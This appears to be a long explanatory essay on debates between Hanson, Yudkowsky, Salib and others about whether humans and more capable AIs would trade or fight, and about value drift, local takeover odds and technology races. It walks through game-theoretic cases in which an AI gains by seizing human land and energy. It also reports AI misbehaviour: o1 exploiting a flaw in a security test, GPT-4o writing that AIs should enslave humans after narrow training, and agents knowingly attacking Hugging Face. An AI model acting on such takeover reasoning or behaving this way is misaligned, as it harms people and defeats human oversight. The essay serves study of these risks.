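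Humans and AIs can trade repeatedly but fight only once. If each round of trade is worth 3, the total exceeds the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack after 1,667 rounds. If both sides expect to trade for at least that long, peace is the best choice for each, provided each trusts the other to keep the peace. A side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

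The paper counts a payment in the distant future as worth as much as a payment today. It says that if later payments were worth less, trade would generally just need more rounds to win. But more rounds do not always help. If each round has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, the two sides can expect 1,000 rounds, worth 3,000 in all, and attacking pays better. Trade wins only if the chance of its ending is below 0.06 percent a round. That allows a fairly generous chance of about 20 percent a year if there is one round a day, but less than 1 percent a year if there is one a month.

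Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a long history of trading with each other have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These findings are about people who could keep being useful to each other, so they are weak evidence about AIs that might stop needing humans.

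In another of their examples, the Portuguese Inquisition imprisoned rich merchants of Jewish descent and took all their assets. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with the Portuguese, because they could not recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the debtor. The seizures damaged the country's trade, but the Inquisition kept the money and carried on. Seizure can therefore benefit the people who carry it out even when it harms the economy as a whole.

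### Objections to peace through trade

Filan doubted that the game would reach its later rounds. If both sides know that AIs will one day be strong enough to take everything, humans have a reason to attack before that day, AIs have a reason to attack before humans do, and so on back to the present. Salib agreed that a predictable end would ruin the arrangement, but replied that most people and countries behave as if their dealings could go on indefinitely. The United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources without much military difficulty, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead, because even an easy conquest involves some losses. However, AIs might expect human work to become worthless within a few years, which Americans do not expect of Guatemalan coffee.

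Trade keeps the peace only while both sides think it may continue. Filan therefore wondered whether it might be better not to find out when human work will lose its value, or at least not to tell the AIs. Salib thought it was probably better to know, because people could then try to change the outcome.

Trade might also arm the AIs. If humans deliver computer chips before an AI delivers the cure it promised, the AI can use the chips to prepare for war. Salib and Goldstein would let AIs keep their rights only if the AIs did not use their wealth to become more dangerous. They would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight, or to keep their activities private. In the interview, Salib suggested that AIs might accept limits on their progress because the limits would reduce their risk of losing everything along with their chance of winning everything. These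 limits work only if humans can check what the AIs are doing.

Filan also asked why AIs would need legal rights when reputation keeps most traders honest. Thieves had recently taken his phone in Britain, and going there to pursue the matter would have cost more than the phone. Salib answered that reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other often, and that large deals between strangers need courts to enforce them. An AI without rights also has a more basic problem, because its owner legally owns the money in its account and can take it at any moment.

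Finally, the proposal conflicts with some other ways of making AI safe. Researchers are developing methods to monitor AIs so closely that even an AI with bad aims would do useful work. Salib said that, in terms of the game, a company that uses such methods to keep all the value an AI produces is attacking the AI. He thought monitoring that only looked for crimes would be compatible with trade. Like Assadi, he suggested letting investors collect part of an AI's earnings, but only up to a fixed limit. The limit matters because any charge on trade makes peace a little less profitable.

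### What human work is worth

A larger weakness of the game is that Salib and Goldstein fix the value of victory at 5,000 but let the value of trade grow without limit. An AI that won could put human land and computers to work, so its winnings would grow too. Whether trade becomes worth more than conquest depends on whether humans produce more of what the AI wants than it could produce with the same resources.

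Even if AIs do everything better than humans, both can still gain from trade, because of comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make 100 chips or write 10 reports, and a human can make 1 chip or write 1 report. The AI gives up 10 chips for every report it writes, while the human gives up only 1. If the human sells reports to the AI for 5 chips each, the AI saves 5 chips on every report, and the human earns 5 chips an hour instead of 1.

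This calculation leaves out the resources that keep the human alive. Suppose the land and power that sustain the human for that hour would yield the AI 20 chips. The AI then gains 5 chips by trading and 20 by taking the land and power. Charging less would not solve the problem, since even a free report saves the AI only 10 chips. A human with secure title and land to spare could rent some of it to the AI instead of writing reports, but would then depend for protection on the law rather than on the AI's need for human work.

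Salib and Goldstein recognise this limit and argue that it depends on what the AI is short of. An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time. If it is short of computer chips, it may want humans to do its routine work, because humans do not need chips to live. They imagine an AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible and hires people to maintain its computers, so that every chip can keep searching for primes. If the AI is short of energy, however, humans use up what it lacks, and it does better to take the energy and let them "starve in the dark". In the chip example, an AI that already had more land and power than it could use might gain only 2 chips by taking the human's share, so it would do better to trade.

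They also argue that more capable AIs may gain more from trade, because every hour an AI spends on a minor task keeps it from something more valuable. Such AIs might also end shortages, for instance by making fusion power work. In the example, though, greater capability could make seizure more attractive. Suppose the AI becomes ten times better at everything and can make 1,000 chips or write 100 reports in an hour. It still gives up 10 chips to write a report, so an hour of human work is worth no more to it than before. But if the same land and power now support ten times as much production, they yield 200 chips. If the AI improves only at making chips, a report becomes worth up to 100 chips to it, which is still less than the 200 from the land and power.

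Filan pointed out that a wage can benefit both sides and still be too low to live on. That would happen here if the human had to pay 20 chips an hour to rent the land and power, which is what the land and power are worth to the AI. He also thought that explaining a job to a human might take more effort than doing it. In a computer centre an AI designed for itself, even sweeping up might need complicated instructions about which brooms to use and which parts to avoid. Salib accepted that either problem could prevent trade and wanted economists to study when it would.

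### A little sunlight

Humans might not need to be useful if they asked for very little. Some people who want faster AI progress argue that superintelligent machines would leave the Earth alone because they would have the rest of the solar system to use. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers them with an analogy. The Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. If machines surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a hole for the Earth would mean giving up that fraction of the light. The same fraction of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is about $77. Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who wants it, even though the sum is a tiny share of his wealth.

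Yudkowsky also does not think humans could buy the sunlight. Arnault would pay $77 for a biscuit only if it were worth more than that to him and he couldn't get one for less elsewhere. Similarly, machines would accept goods in exchange for the Earth's sunlight only if humans could make more with it than the machines could, which would be strange if the machines were better at everything. He adds that comparative advantage did not make it more profitable for Europeans to trade with Native Americans than to take their land.

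Yudkowsky expects that some machines would not be content with much less than the whole Sun, even if most would be, because companies profit from AIs that work persistently on hard problems. He cites a security test in which the program that OpenAI's model o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another flaw in the test system, started the program itself and had it return the secret text that counted as the solution.

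Yudkowsky claims only to have refuted the argument that machines would spare the Earth because the solar system is so large. If the machines cared about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

His critics reply that the machines would not need to care very much. An AI with even a slight concern for humans might give up less than a billionth of its income for them. Yudkowsky accepted this in an interview, *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, but thought that making an AI care slightly was as hard as making it care fully. He compared it to running Windows 11 on a computer for only a tiny fraction of the time, which still requires somebody to write all of Windows 11. The comparison is convincing if programmers have to write an AI's concern for people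 line by line. It is less convincing if AIs learn from human writing and then from training in how to help people, because they might pick up some concern from both. But if that concern is partial or distorted, an AI might not care whether people can live freely as they do now.

Critics also object to the comparison with Arnault. Very many people and causes could use $77 of his money, but there is only one humanity, and machines deciding whether to let it survive would find it hard to overlook. This makes it more likely that a slight concern for humans would have some effect, but it doesn't give machines a reason to have that concern.

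A purely selfish AI might spare humans as insurance, because it cannot be sure it will never meet something stronger, such as an alien civilisation that cares how the AI treated its makers. If sparing the Earth takes 4.5 ten-billionths of its income, the AI should be willing to give that up to avoid even a one-in-two-billion risk of losing everything. But it might use fewer resources by scanning human brains and keeping the scans in case anyone ever wanted them. It would also have to consider strangers who might punish it for sparing humans.

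The Earth may also be worth more to the machines than its share of sunlight suggests. In the Bankless interview, Yudkowsky said that they could begin to colonise the universe slightly sooner if they used all the readily available energy on the Earth's surface. *But why would the AI kill us?*, an online post about machines that are indifferent to life, points out that living things also contain a lot of energy. And when machines first become able to take over, the Earth will be nearly everything that either side has. Humans may still have some bargaining power then, but they will be asking for a large share of the available resources. They will have little bargaining power left by the time the Earth is a trivial part of what the machines have.

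### Selfish machines and the cost of policing

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how much policing an economy of purely selfish machines would need. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson pointed out that the people in economists' simplest models are selfish, immortal, all-knowing and infallible, and that critics usually complain that these people are not human enough. He thought a global economy of selfish agents "could survive just fine" with somewhat more policing, and he suspected that this disagreement was why Yudkowsky feared AIs even without a local takeover.

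Hanson also noted that economists usually assume perfect enforcement of every deal. That assumption is harmless in many models, but it settles the question in advance when one side might be able to take over the courts. A global economy could survive without any humans. Selfish machines would pay for policing that protected their own trade. They would protect humans too if humans paid enough, or if robbing humans would make all property less secure. One reader of Hanson's post wrote that assuming humans would keep their property rights in the long term "seems like science fiction".

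Trade can make policing easier even when it cannot replace it. In the chip example, an AI that does not trade with the human gains 20 chips an hour by seizing the land and power. If the AI also buys a report from the human for 5 chips, robbing the human ends the saving from that trade, so the net gain falls to 15. Losing 16 chips an hour to damage and punishment is then enough to make the seizure not worthwhile. Once the AI is ten times better at everything, the net gain is 195, and a 16-chip penalty is far too small.

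Trade can protect humans for a long time if AIs remain short of something that humans do not use, such as computer chips. If AIs come to want the land and power that keep humans alive, trade only delays the point at which AIs gain more from seizure. Humans could still use the delay to save, to bring AIs under the law and, as Salib suggested, to slow the growth of AI capabilities. But the delay may be shorter than it looks if both sides can predict when human work will stop being worth its cost, because each will then have a reason to strike first.

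## Value change as generational change

Even if the courts keep working, machines keep respecting property, and humans have plenty to live on, machines would still control how most of the world's wealth is spent, and they might spend it on things that nobody alive today cares about. Hanson thought humans should mind this about as much as old people mind that the young will run the world after them. Old people keep their savings, and few people regard it as a catastrophe that the young want different things.

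### What each generation passes on

In "Two Visions of Heritage", Hanson described what people inherit as a huge stock of innovations, including the designs of cells, bodies and human minds, and the habits of the hunting, farming and industrial economies. The stock contains values as well as knowledge, and competition produced most of it. The newer layers grow faster than the older ones, so people switch to them when they can, as hunters did when they took up farming. Ems would leave most of biology behind but keep human minds and industrial habits, and later designers might move the contents of those minds into new kinds of mind. Hanson expected values to keep changing throughout. He thought the present generation could do little more than avoid disasters and add to the stock.

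In 2017 Hanson explained why he did not want to stop values from changing between generations. Wills, contracts and long-lived organisations had never kept one generation in charge of the next. Some people wanted today's humans to control all their successors, biological or robotic, even after those successors became far more capable. Hanson called this a very hard problem and "not obviously worth solving".

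Hanson later told Katja Grace that it would also be unfair. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases their conversation in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Hanson said that parents raise children to resemble them but let them choose some things for themselves. He also thought it would have gone badly if people in 1960 had decided what all future computers could be like, because people learn about most things by building them. Grace asked whether humanity could at least delay, to gain more control over future values. Hanson doubted that a delay would matter in the long run. He was more afraid that people would coordinate worldwide to prevent change, never leave the solar system, and slowly decay.

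A reader commenting on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* argues that humanity has time to understand value drift before allowing much of it. If civilisation might last a billion years, a thousand-year pause would take up a millionth of that time. Hanson worries that such a pause would never end, because the institutions able to enforce it could also extend it.

When Yudkowsky asked for an example of a future change in values, Hanson described an em that minds death only mildly. This change is easy to accept because the em's circumstances have changed more than its values. A human who dies loses every memory and skill, while an em with an hour-old copy loses only an hour. Many people alive today might feel the same way about death if they could copy themselves. It would be much harder to accept successors who did not mind anybody's death, or who felt nothing at all, and Hanson's example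 gives no reason to expect values to stop changing before then.

### A future with nothing in it to value

In his reply, Yudkowsky also asked Hanson whether he would regard any change in values as an overwhelming disaster, and which good things he expected to exist even if almost nobody valued them. Yudkowsky reasoned that if very few future agents want what you want, the future should contain very little that is good by your standards, except for things that almost any agent would produce for its own reasons. If there are no such things, he argued, Hanson had described "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it.

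Hanson answered that he was describing the universe as it is, not as he wanted it to be. He gave the example of the em and left the other two questions open.

Behind Yudkowsky's questions is his view that human minds are a "tiny human dot" in the space of possible minds. He used humour as an example, arguing that it depends on particular features of the human mind that most possible minds lack. He therefore thought that predicting aliens will have no sense of humour was hardly a claim at all, although it sounds bold and specific to people who assume that minds have one by default.

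An invented example shows how much the estimated odds of a good future change if future minds are not treated as random. Suppose a future is worth having only if its inhabitants have all of twenty traits, such as humour, curiosity and a capacity for joy. If a mind has an even chance of each, only about one mind in a million has all twenty. If inheritance or training gives it a 95 percent chance of each, 36 percent of minds have all twenty. The chances are higher still if a future with eighteen of the traits would also be good.

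In 2025, Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the process that formed a mind reveals little about what the mind will want later. In their view, nobody could have predicted from natural selection that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, an artificial sweetener, and likewise nobody can predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful. Hanson (2025) attacked the assumption of randomness in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, replying that this argument would condemn any descendants who change through selection or training, including biological ones. He divides them into a small "us" and a big "them". If nobody can predict what "they" will want, and "they" will be strong enough to kill "us", then by the same reasoning "they" must never exist.

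Hanson doubted that joy is rare among minds, that training reveals nothing about what an AI will want later, and that people can influence AIs only at the start. His reply succeeds against the extreme claim that training reveals nothing. But the argument against AIs can survive in a weaker form, because people can predict a good deal about their grandchildren, who will have nearly the same kind of brain, but less about a mind with a different structure and upbringing.

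Readers of the review disagreed about how predictable a mind's desires are. Falk Lieder argued that the taste for ice cream was foreseeable because evolution gave animals rough detectors for useful things such as sugar and fat, which also respond to anything new with the same features. Erich Grunewald replied that poetry, chess and monasticism are much harder to derive from natural selection, although they are widespread and important parts of human life. He took this as support for the view that what a mind ends up wanting is hard to predict from how it evolved.

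One of the book's authors answered Hanson with a comparison to engines. A knowledgeable engineer can alter an engine without ruining it, but random changes to the blueprint will stop it working. Another reader pointed out that hearts have changed for 500 million years without an engineer and still pump. Selection preserved the pumping because animals die without it. So unguided change can preserve a value if the minds that hold it do better than their rivals. Hanson similarly told Grace that he expected values with a function to last, but was less sure about those that are by-products of something else. In a machine economy, honesty between trading partners probably has a function, but enjoyment of music may not.

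### How far human values have moved

Hanson thinks people underestimate how much values have already changed. According to Lantz, Hanson told Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote *Dos Capital*, that people from the distant past would object to how we neglect their gods, family lines and elders, talk back to authority, and put romance before duty to family. Mowshowitz thought most of them would come to approve of the modern world after the initial shock. He would also be mostly content with a galaxy full of people who had the values of China in 2000 BC, because humans seem to adapt to their surroundings in ways he can broadly accept.

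Grace suggested that some core values, such as the wish to experience happiness, had stayed the same. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asked how general such a core should be. Someone might accept the loss of a favourite song if hip hop survives, the loss of hip hop if music survives, and the loss of music if people still enjoy something difficult and expressive. He saw no principle for deciding where to stop.

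All of these changes took place in human brains, however, so they show that culture can move values a long way within the range such brains allow, but are little evidence about minds outside that range. Hanson accepts that AIs other than ems could in principle have any values. He expects them to stay near human values for a while because they will take over jobs and social roles from humans.

### What machines inherit

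Ems would start with all the values of the people they copy. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson makes the bolder claim that other AIs are "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever shapes the behaviour of that person and their descendants, and argues that for at least ten thousand years most human genes in this sense have been cultural. AIs count as descendants on this definition because developers are now giving them human tendencies such as laughter, friendship, and a liking for art and law, which they will pass on to the AIs they help to build. Hanson compares people who fear AIs to people who would ban anyone from leaving Earth because settlers in space might one day outnumber those who stayed.

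The definition does not settle whether humans should be content with such descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that spread their genes, but people need not want that, and many choose to have no children. Behaviour can also survive without the experience that made it valuable. Grace told Hanson that a process that makes a number go up but enjoys nothing would lack what she cares about. He suggested that customers would pay at least 5 percent more for servants with real experiences. She thought customers might prefer servants without them.

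Research on today's models supports part of Hanson's claim. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. The larger models chose more consistently, as though from a single ranking of outcomes, but developers had not intended some of the rankings. GPT-4o, for example, valued lives in some countries well above lives in others. Answers to such questions can depend on the wording, so they are imperfect evidence of what a model would do.

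*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) found that a little training can change a model's values broadly. GPT-4o was trained on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. It then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes wrote that AIs should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting flawed code. It seems that the model had learned human ideas of good and bad character, and that this narrow training moved it from good towards bad.

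AIs can also pass on values in ways that people cannot see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. A second copy of the original model developed the same preference after training on those lists, which never mentioned owls. This did not generally work when the two models had different origins. Hanson is therefore right that AIs can inherit values from one another, but their makers may not know which ones.

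An agent can also know human values without acting on them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 recognised that the attack was unethical and carried it out anyway.

A comment under Hanson's review quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Breeders made dogs friendly by choosing which ones could reproduce, and people still choose which AIs to build and release. The comparison is reassuring as long as people make that choice. Once machines design their successors for jobs that other machines have created, the human-shaped roles Hanson relies on may disappear.

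### How fast values might change

Earlier generations handed over control slowly. In "AI Risk, Again", a March 2023 post in the collection *Our Future*, Hanson says the economy now doubles every fifteen years and expects the doubling time to fall to a few months or less. Elsewhere in the collection, he suggests assuming that different kinds of social change speed up together unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

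The following illustration applies that assumption literally, with values changing by a fixed amount each time the economy doubles. At today's pace, the economy doubles twice in a human generation of thirty years. If it doubled every month, it would double 360 times in that period, producing 180 generations' worth of change in one human generation. In the last column of the table, each generation is assumed to keep 95 percent of the previous generation's values.

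| Time at one doubling a month | Doublings | Generations of change | Original values remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 24 | 12 | 54% |
| about 8 years | 100 | 50 | 8% |
| 30 years | 360 | 180 | 0.01% |

The growth in the last row is impossible, because 360 doublings would multiply the economy by about 10^108, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Growth would have to slow long before then. But Hanson once guessed that the em era would last two years, and even in that time a retired human would live through twelve generations of change.

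Values may not change as fast as the economy grows. An economy can double by building more of the same machines, and Hanson himself told Mowshowitz that growth disrupted people's lives more a century ago than it does now. Values that serve a purpose might also stop eroding, whereas the table applies the same rate of erosion to all values.

Hanson gave another answer to the worry about speed in his 2025 review, where he asked why clock time should matter more than the pace of events as the main creatures of the time experience them. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience thirty years as thirty thousand, and might find the change gradual. But the comparison with generations is supposed to reassure humans, who would still be living at the old speed. Parents usually have decades to influence their children, while a human in the em era might have only weeks before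 the next generation took over.

### Being wanted and being tolerated

Grace has compared what humans would gain from law with what they would gain from shared values. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves share values in one sense, but that gives neither a reason to help the other. Those who want AIs to share human values mean that the AIs should want what is good for humans. Grace thought this would in principle be far better than trade, since a world economy devoted to pleasing you would do much more for you than one that only sold you things.

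Even a little concern among machines for what humans value could be worth more than human property. Suppose humans own 0.1 percent of the economy and machines own the rest. If machines spend 1 percent of their wealth on things that humans would also value, they spend about ten times everything humans own. As the human share shrinks, the amount of good in the world depends more on what machines want, even if all property rights remain secure.

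Grace nevertheless expected people to rely mainly on law, because outsiders can check whether someone follows a rule more easily than whether they have good values. It is hard to find out whether a company gives its workers proper toilet breaks, and nearly impossible to find out whether its decisions about them are the best for everyone. The problem is worse with minds cleverer than our own, whose actions are hard to predict even when we know their aims. Most people will also have no part in building any given AI, so they would have to trust whoever did. Grace made an exception for a first AI so powerful that only its programmer had any say, a case discussed in "When one AI's values would decide the outcome".

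Hanson treats differences in values mostly as an ordinary business expense. In "AI Risk, Again" he notes that managers and political leaders already take extra income at the expense of the people they serve, and take more from those who are culturally distant from them. Humans would be more distant from machine managers, but he thought they could tolerate losses two or four times as large. If managers now take 5 percent of an owner's income, quadrupling that leaves the owner with 80 percent instead of 95. In an economy that doubles every month, growth would make up the difference in about a week. This calculation covers only what human owners receive, not what the machines do with the rest.

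### Hanson's later worry about human culture

Hanson has since become alarmed about changes in human values, a problem he calls *cultural drift*. In the past, many separate cultures competed, and those with harmful habits tended to shrink or copy their neighbours. He argues that the world now has fewer distinct cultures, that wealth and peace protect them from the results of their mistakes, and that they change faster. Harmful habits can therefore spread unchecked, and he regards falling birth rates as a leading example. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage in which he describes "how very betrayed and adrift" he feels and says that he can't stay loyal to his culture.

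His two positions are consistent in that he never claimed all change is good, and the change he accepted in 2008 came from competition. Cultural drift worries him because competition no longer corrects it. His most confident prediction to Grace was that our descendants will be well adapted to their circumstances, and an interview summary from The Trajectory's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* uses adaptiveness as the test for whatever comes after humanity.

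But the worry does weaken the comparison with generations. If values are now changing for the worse from one human generation to the next, it is less comforting that machines will continue this kind of change. Hanson has also moved closer to the people he criticised in 2017 for wanting to control their successors. In *The End Of Culture* he writes that the most promising remedies would replace accidental changes in culture with "deliberate steering".

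In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that AIs or ems will end the drift if they arrive before present civilisation falls. Most people resist letting markets control more of human life, but they may allow markets to shape the lives of AIs, and he thinks competition there could be strong enough to keep AI cultures healthy. This could fail if people who love AIs too much shield them from competition, or if people who fear them too much force them to conform to human culture. On this view, aligning AIs with present human values could pass the drift on to them.

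A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become better adapted, when "the obvious adaptation would be to cut us out of the loop altogether". Competition would preserve whatever helps AIs earn money and multiply. That may include honesty and respect for contracts, which would help keep human owners safe, but it might include none of the things Yudkowsky asked about in 2008.

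## When one AI's values would decide the outcome

Competition can restrain machines only while they have competitors. After a local takeover, one AI would be stronger than everybody else combined, and the future would depend on that AI's values. Hanson accepted this point in 2008, and in 2017 he used it to argue about what people should be working on at the time.

### When the usual restraints stop working

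In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, Hanson argued that society at large has two main reasons to worry about AI in advance: the chance of a local takeover, and an ambition to keep every later generation under the control of the present one. He doubted that this ambition was worth pursuing. People with neither reason can mostly leave the matter to developers, who lose their investment and face liability and retaliation if a system gets out of control.

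Outsiders can accept this because law, competition, social norms and politics restrain whatever the developers build. All four depend on the rest of the world being stronger than the offender. A court needs police who can enforce its judgments, and customers who leave hurt only a firm that needs customers. Disapproval matters to those who depend on other people's goodwill, and a political coalition can shut out only someone weaker than itself. An AI stronger than everyone else combined might escape all four restraints, and Hanson agreed that safety would then depend more on how its makers designed it.

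He defined a local takeover narrowly. It starts with a team and an AI that are both tiny by world standards. The team finds a much better overall design for the AI, and the improved AI helps it find several more. Alternatively, the AI grows past some size at which its abilities jump. Within hours to months, while other teams improve much less, this one system outdoes the rest of the world, including rival AIs, in at least one decisive task, such as stealing resources or inventing things. So someone could believe that machines will soon be far cleverer than people, and that the economy will grow many times faster, without believing in a local takeover.

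Hanson later added to the post a Twitter poll that offered three reasons for concern: a takeover, value drift, and a collapse of property rights. He writes little about the third in the post. This leaves a gap in his argument, because if property rights collapsed among many AIs, the values of those AIs would matter a great deal even without a takeover.

### Two places to disagree

The amount that depends on AI values is a sum:

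*t* × *L* + (1 − *t*) × *D*,

where *t* is the chance of a local takeover, *L* is how much of the future's worth depends on AI values if one happens, and *D* is how much depends on them in a distributed takeoff. The figures below are invented and put *L* and *D* on a scale from 0 to 100.

| View | *t* | *L* | *D* | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takeover is unlikely, and law would protect humans among many AIs | 1% | 100 | 2 | about 3 |
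| A takeover is as likely as not, but law would protect humans otherwise | 50% | 100 | 2 | 51 |
| A takeover is unlikely, but law would not protect humans among many AIs | 1% | 100 | 50 | about 51 |

The first row is close to Hanson's view. The other two rows each change one number from the first, and their totals are almost equal to each other. Hanson and his critics have mostly argued about *t*, but someone who agreed with him about *t* could still think AI values are seventeen times as important as he does.

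Yudkowsky disagreed with him about both numbers. In a November 2008 comment, Yudkowsky warned that many unfriendly AI projects might keep pace with one another and trade improvements. They could then compromise among themselves, rise together, and "eat the biosphere".

The sum measures how much depends on values. Finding the value of working on them today requires multiplying each term by the share of the problem that early work could solve. Hanson thinks this share is small in a distributed takeoff because people can correct machines as their faults appear. His case against early work therefore holds only if *t* is small and either *D* is small or later work is good enough.

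### Whether expecting a race creates one

Estimates of *t* may affect *t* itself. Hanson made this point in "Total Tech Wars", a post of 29 November 2008 from his debate with Yudkowsky. Carl Shulman had just written that any American or Chinese president who understood what ems could do would nationalise a firm about to build them. Hanson replied that every new technology produces winners and losers, so people can describe any new technology as a conflict, and any conflict as a total war. If one side believes that the other will accept only complete victory, it stops cooperating, tolerates no dissent, and puts everything into winning. He wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does.

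Big changes in technology make this worse because they make outcomes less certain, which gives hope to those behind and frightens those ahead. Hanson admitted that ems could bring an unusually large change. If the last obstacle were the cost of computers, ems would replace human workers gradually as prices fell. But if computers were already cheap and one group made the final breakthrough in modelling brain cells, that group could suddenly become enormously rich. It might share the benefits through ordinary business, or it might turn its gains into weapons because it expected its rivals to do the same.

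Hanson asked people to be careful how they talked about such races and not to treat others' talk as strong evidence that one had begun. He noted that governments have wasted money on many technology races they thought they had to win, and that they overestimate the advantage of being first.

Yudkowsky answered that he had never used so inflammatory a phrase as "total tech war", and that the technology itself decides whether the winner takes everything. He described three kinds of technological landscape:

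- **Smooth.** No project ends up dominant, even if nobody shares technology.
- **Fairly steep.** If projects keep their advances to themselves, one of them pulls ahead and dominates the rest. If they share, none can.
- **Cliffs.** Progress comes in jumps or is hard to share. Even if everyone tries to share, one project will eventually make a discovery that gives it the option of taking over. A project might also leave the sharing agreement, go on watching what the others publish, and build up a private lead.

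Only the second landscape, he wrote, allows self-fulfilling prophecies. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there, and AI in the third.

An invented example shows why. Two projects each decide whether to share their technology or race in secret. The table gives one project's average payoff.

| One project's choice | The other's choice | Smooth | Fairly steep | Cliffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
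| Share | Share | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share | Race | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Race | Share | 6 | 6 | 100 |
| Race | Race | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In the smooth landscape, sharing is the better choice whatever the other project does. In the fairly steep one, sharing is better only if the other project is less than 50 percent likely to race, so a rumour that one project is racing can lead the other to race too. In the landscape with cliffs, racing is better whatever the other project does, so reassurances don't help. An agreement could still help, but only if each side could check that the other was keeping it.

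Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that people can see anything as winner-take-all merely because they expect others to see it that way, so Yudkowsky needed some further reason to think AI was different. He needed a very good reason if he thought AI was far more extreme than any earlier technology.

### A world with nobody in charge

The next day, in "Singletons Rule OK", Yudkowsky said he could not understand why Hanson disliked winner-take-all scenarios so strongly. He argued that a technology that lets somebody rule the world does not determine how they will use it, since some possible AIs would take everything and others would leave people alone. He himself found a future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent".

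Yudkowsky based part of this on Hanson's own work about a race to burn the "cosmic commons", in which colonists use up the resources of space as fast as they can because anything they leave will go to someone else. Colonists that put everything into sending out more colonists spread fastest, so they come to make up most of the population. Yudkowsky thought some worldwide authority had to prevent this. If no AI could improve fast enough to provide one, he would want ems to set up a constitution, enforced by the computers they ran on and controlled by majority vote. So *D* would still be large for him even if he came to agree with Hanson about *t*.

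Yudkowsky asked Hanson for a similar fallback, in case Hanson became convinced that one project could outgrow the world. Hanson first said that if he knew he was in a total war, he would fight. Yudkowsky thought this was a poor answer because someone in that position should first look for ways to avoid the war. Hanson then said he "might well join" Yudkowsky's coalition given those assumptions, which included that other projects would take over the world if this one did not.

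Hanson thought that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world sounds like a declaration of war on everybody else. Yudkowsky objected that he was only writing a computer program, and that he cooperated with the world every time he shopped at a supermarket. Hanson compared the situation to that of a person about to step on an ant, who may not think of this as a war but will suffer for it if the ant turns out to be much stronger than it looks. Even if AIs cannot easily take over the world, projects that announce such a plan could provoke a serious conflict.

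Overestimating *t* could start the race that makes a takeover more likely, and the sum does not include this harm. The risk of underestimating *t* is that the first overwhelmingly powerful AI could have values nobody chose.

James Miller, another contributor to the debate, suggested that the two men might both be right about different periods. Perhaps no group could dominate the early em economy, but an AI might later outgrow that economy. Hanson's condition could therefore hold for years and then fail.

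### Reasons for urgency without a takeover

The computer engineer Wei Dai drafted a reply to Hanson's post in August 2017, the month of the poll. He listed four "disjunctive" reasons to work on alignment soon even if no single AI takes over, meaning that any one of them would be enough.

His first reason is that property rights will probably not survive a large difference in ability between humans and AIs. This is the same as Yudkowsky's objection to premise 3.

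The second concerns cost. Giving an AI the right values and keeping them from drifting is extra work for its designers and probably makes the AI more expensive to build and run. Aligned AIs that arrive late may never catch up. Suppose aligned and unaligned AIs start with equal wealth, the unaligned ones double theirs every month, and the aligned ones grow 10 percent more slowly. After two years the aligned AIs own about 16 percent of the total. A commenter on Hanson's post argues the opposite: a developer who loses control of an AI bears the loss directly and so has good reason to pay for control. But a developer can keep perfect control of an AI and still use it against other people's interests, and no developer can lose more than it owns, however large the harm.

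Dai's third reason is that AIs may come to control most of the economy at a pace that seems slow to them but fast to humans. Human values would then have little influence on the future even if property rights held ("Losing influence while the law still holds").

The fourth does not depend on property. AIs much cleverer than humans might learn to change what people believe and want through propaganda, cults or very persuasive philosophy. Dai did not know how he would protect his own mind without an equally capable AI on his side. Courts can return stolen land, but they would struggle to help someone who was persuaded to give it away and is still glad they did.

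The chance that at least one of these four reasons is right depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and each has a 20 percent chance of being right, that chance is about 59 percent. But all four are more likely to be right if AIs quickly become much more capable than humans. In the extreme case where they are all right or all wrong together, the chance is 20 percent.

### Waiting for real systems

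Hanson answers such lists by saying that a problem can be real without being worth much work yet. He explained this most fully in a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He argued that people will know more about AI later, and that money saved now will have grown by then. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to start a research field on nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have done almost nothing useful, because they had no idea what the systems would look like.

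Most safety work today deals with things that exist. Engineers learn from car crashes because crashes are frequent and each one is small. They also analyse nuclear accidents that have never happened, by going through a particular design and asking what follows if a pipe bursts or a strut breaks. Hanson doubted that anyone could do the same for an abstract idea of AI. He wanted some people to keep checking whether the time for such work had come, and thought a dozen, or perhaps a hundred, might be enough. He also feared that too many early warnings would make the public ignore later ones, as he thought had happened with enthusiasm for space colonies.

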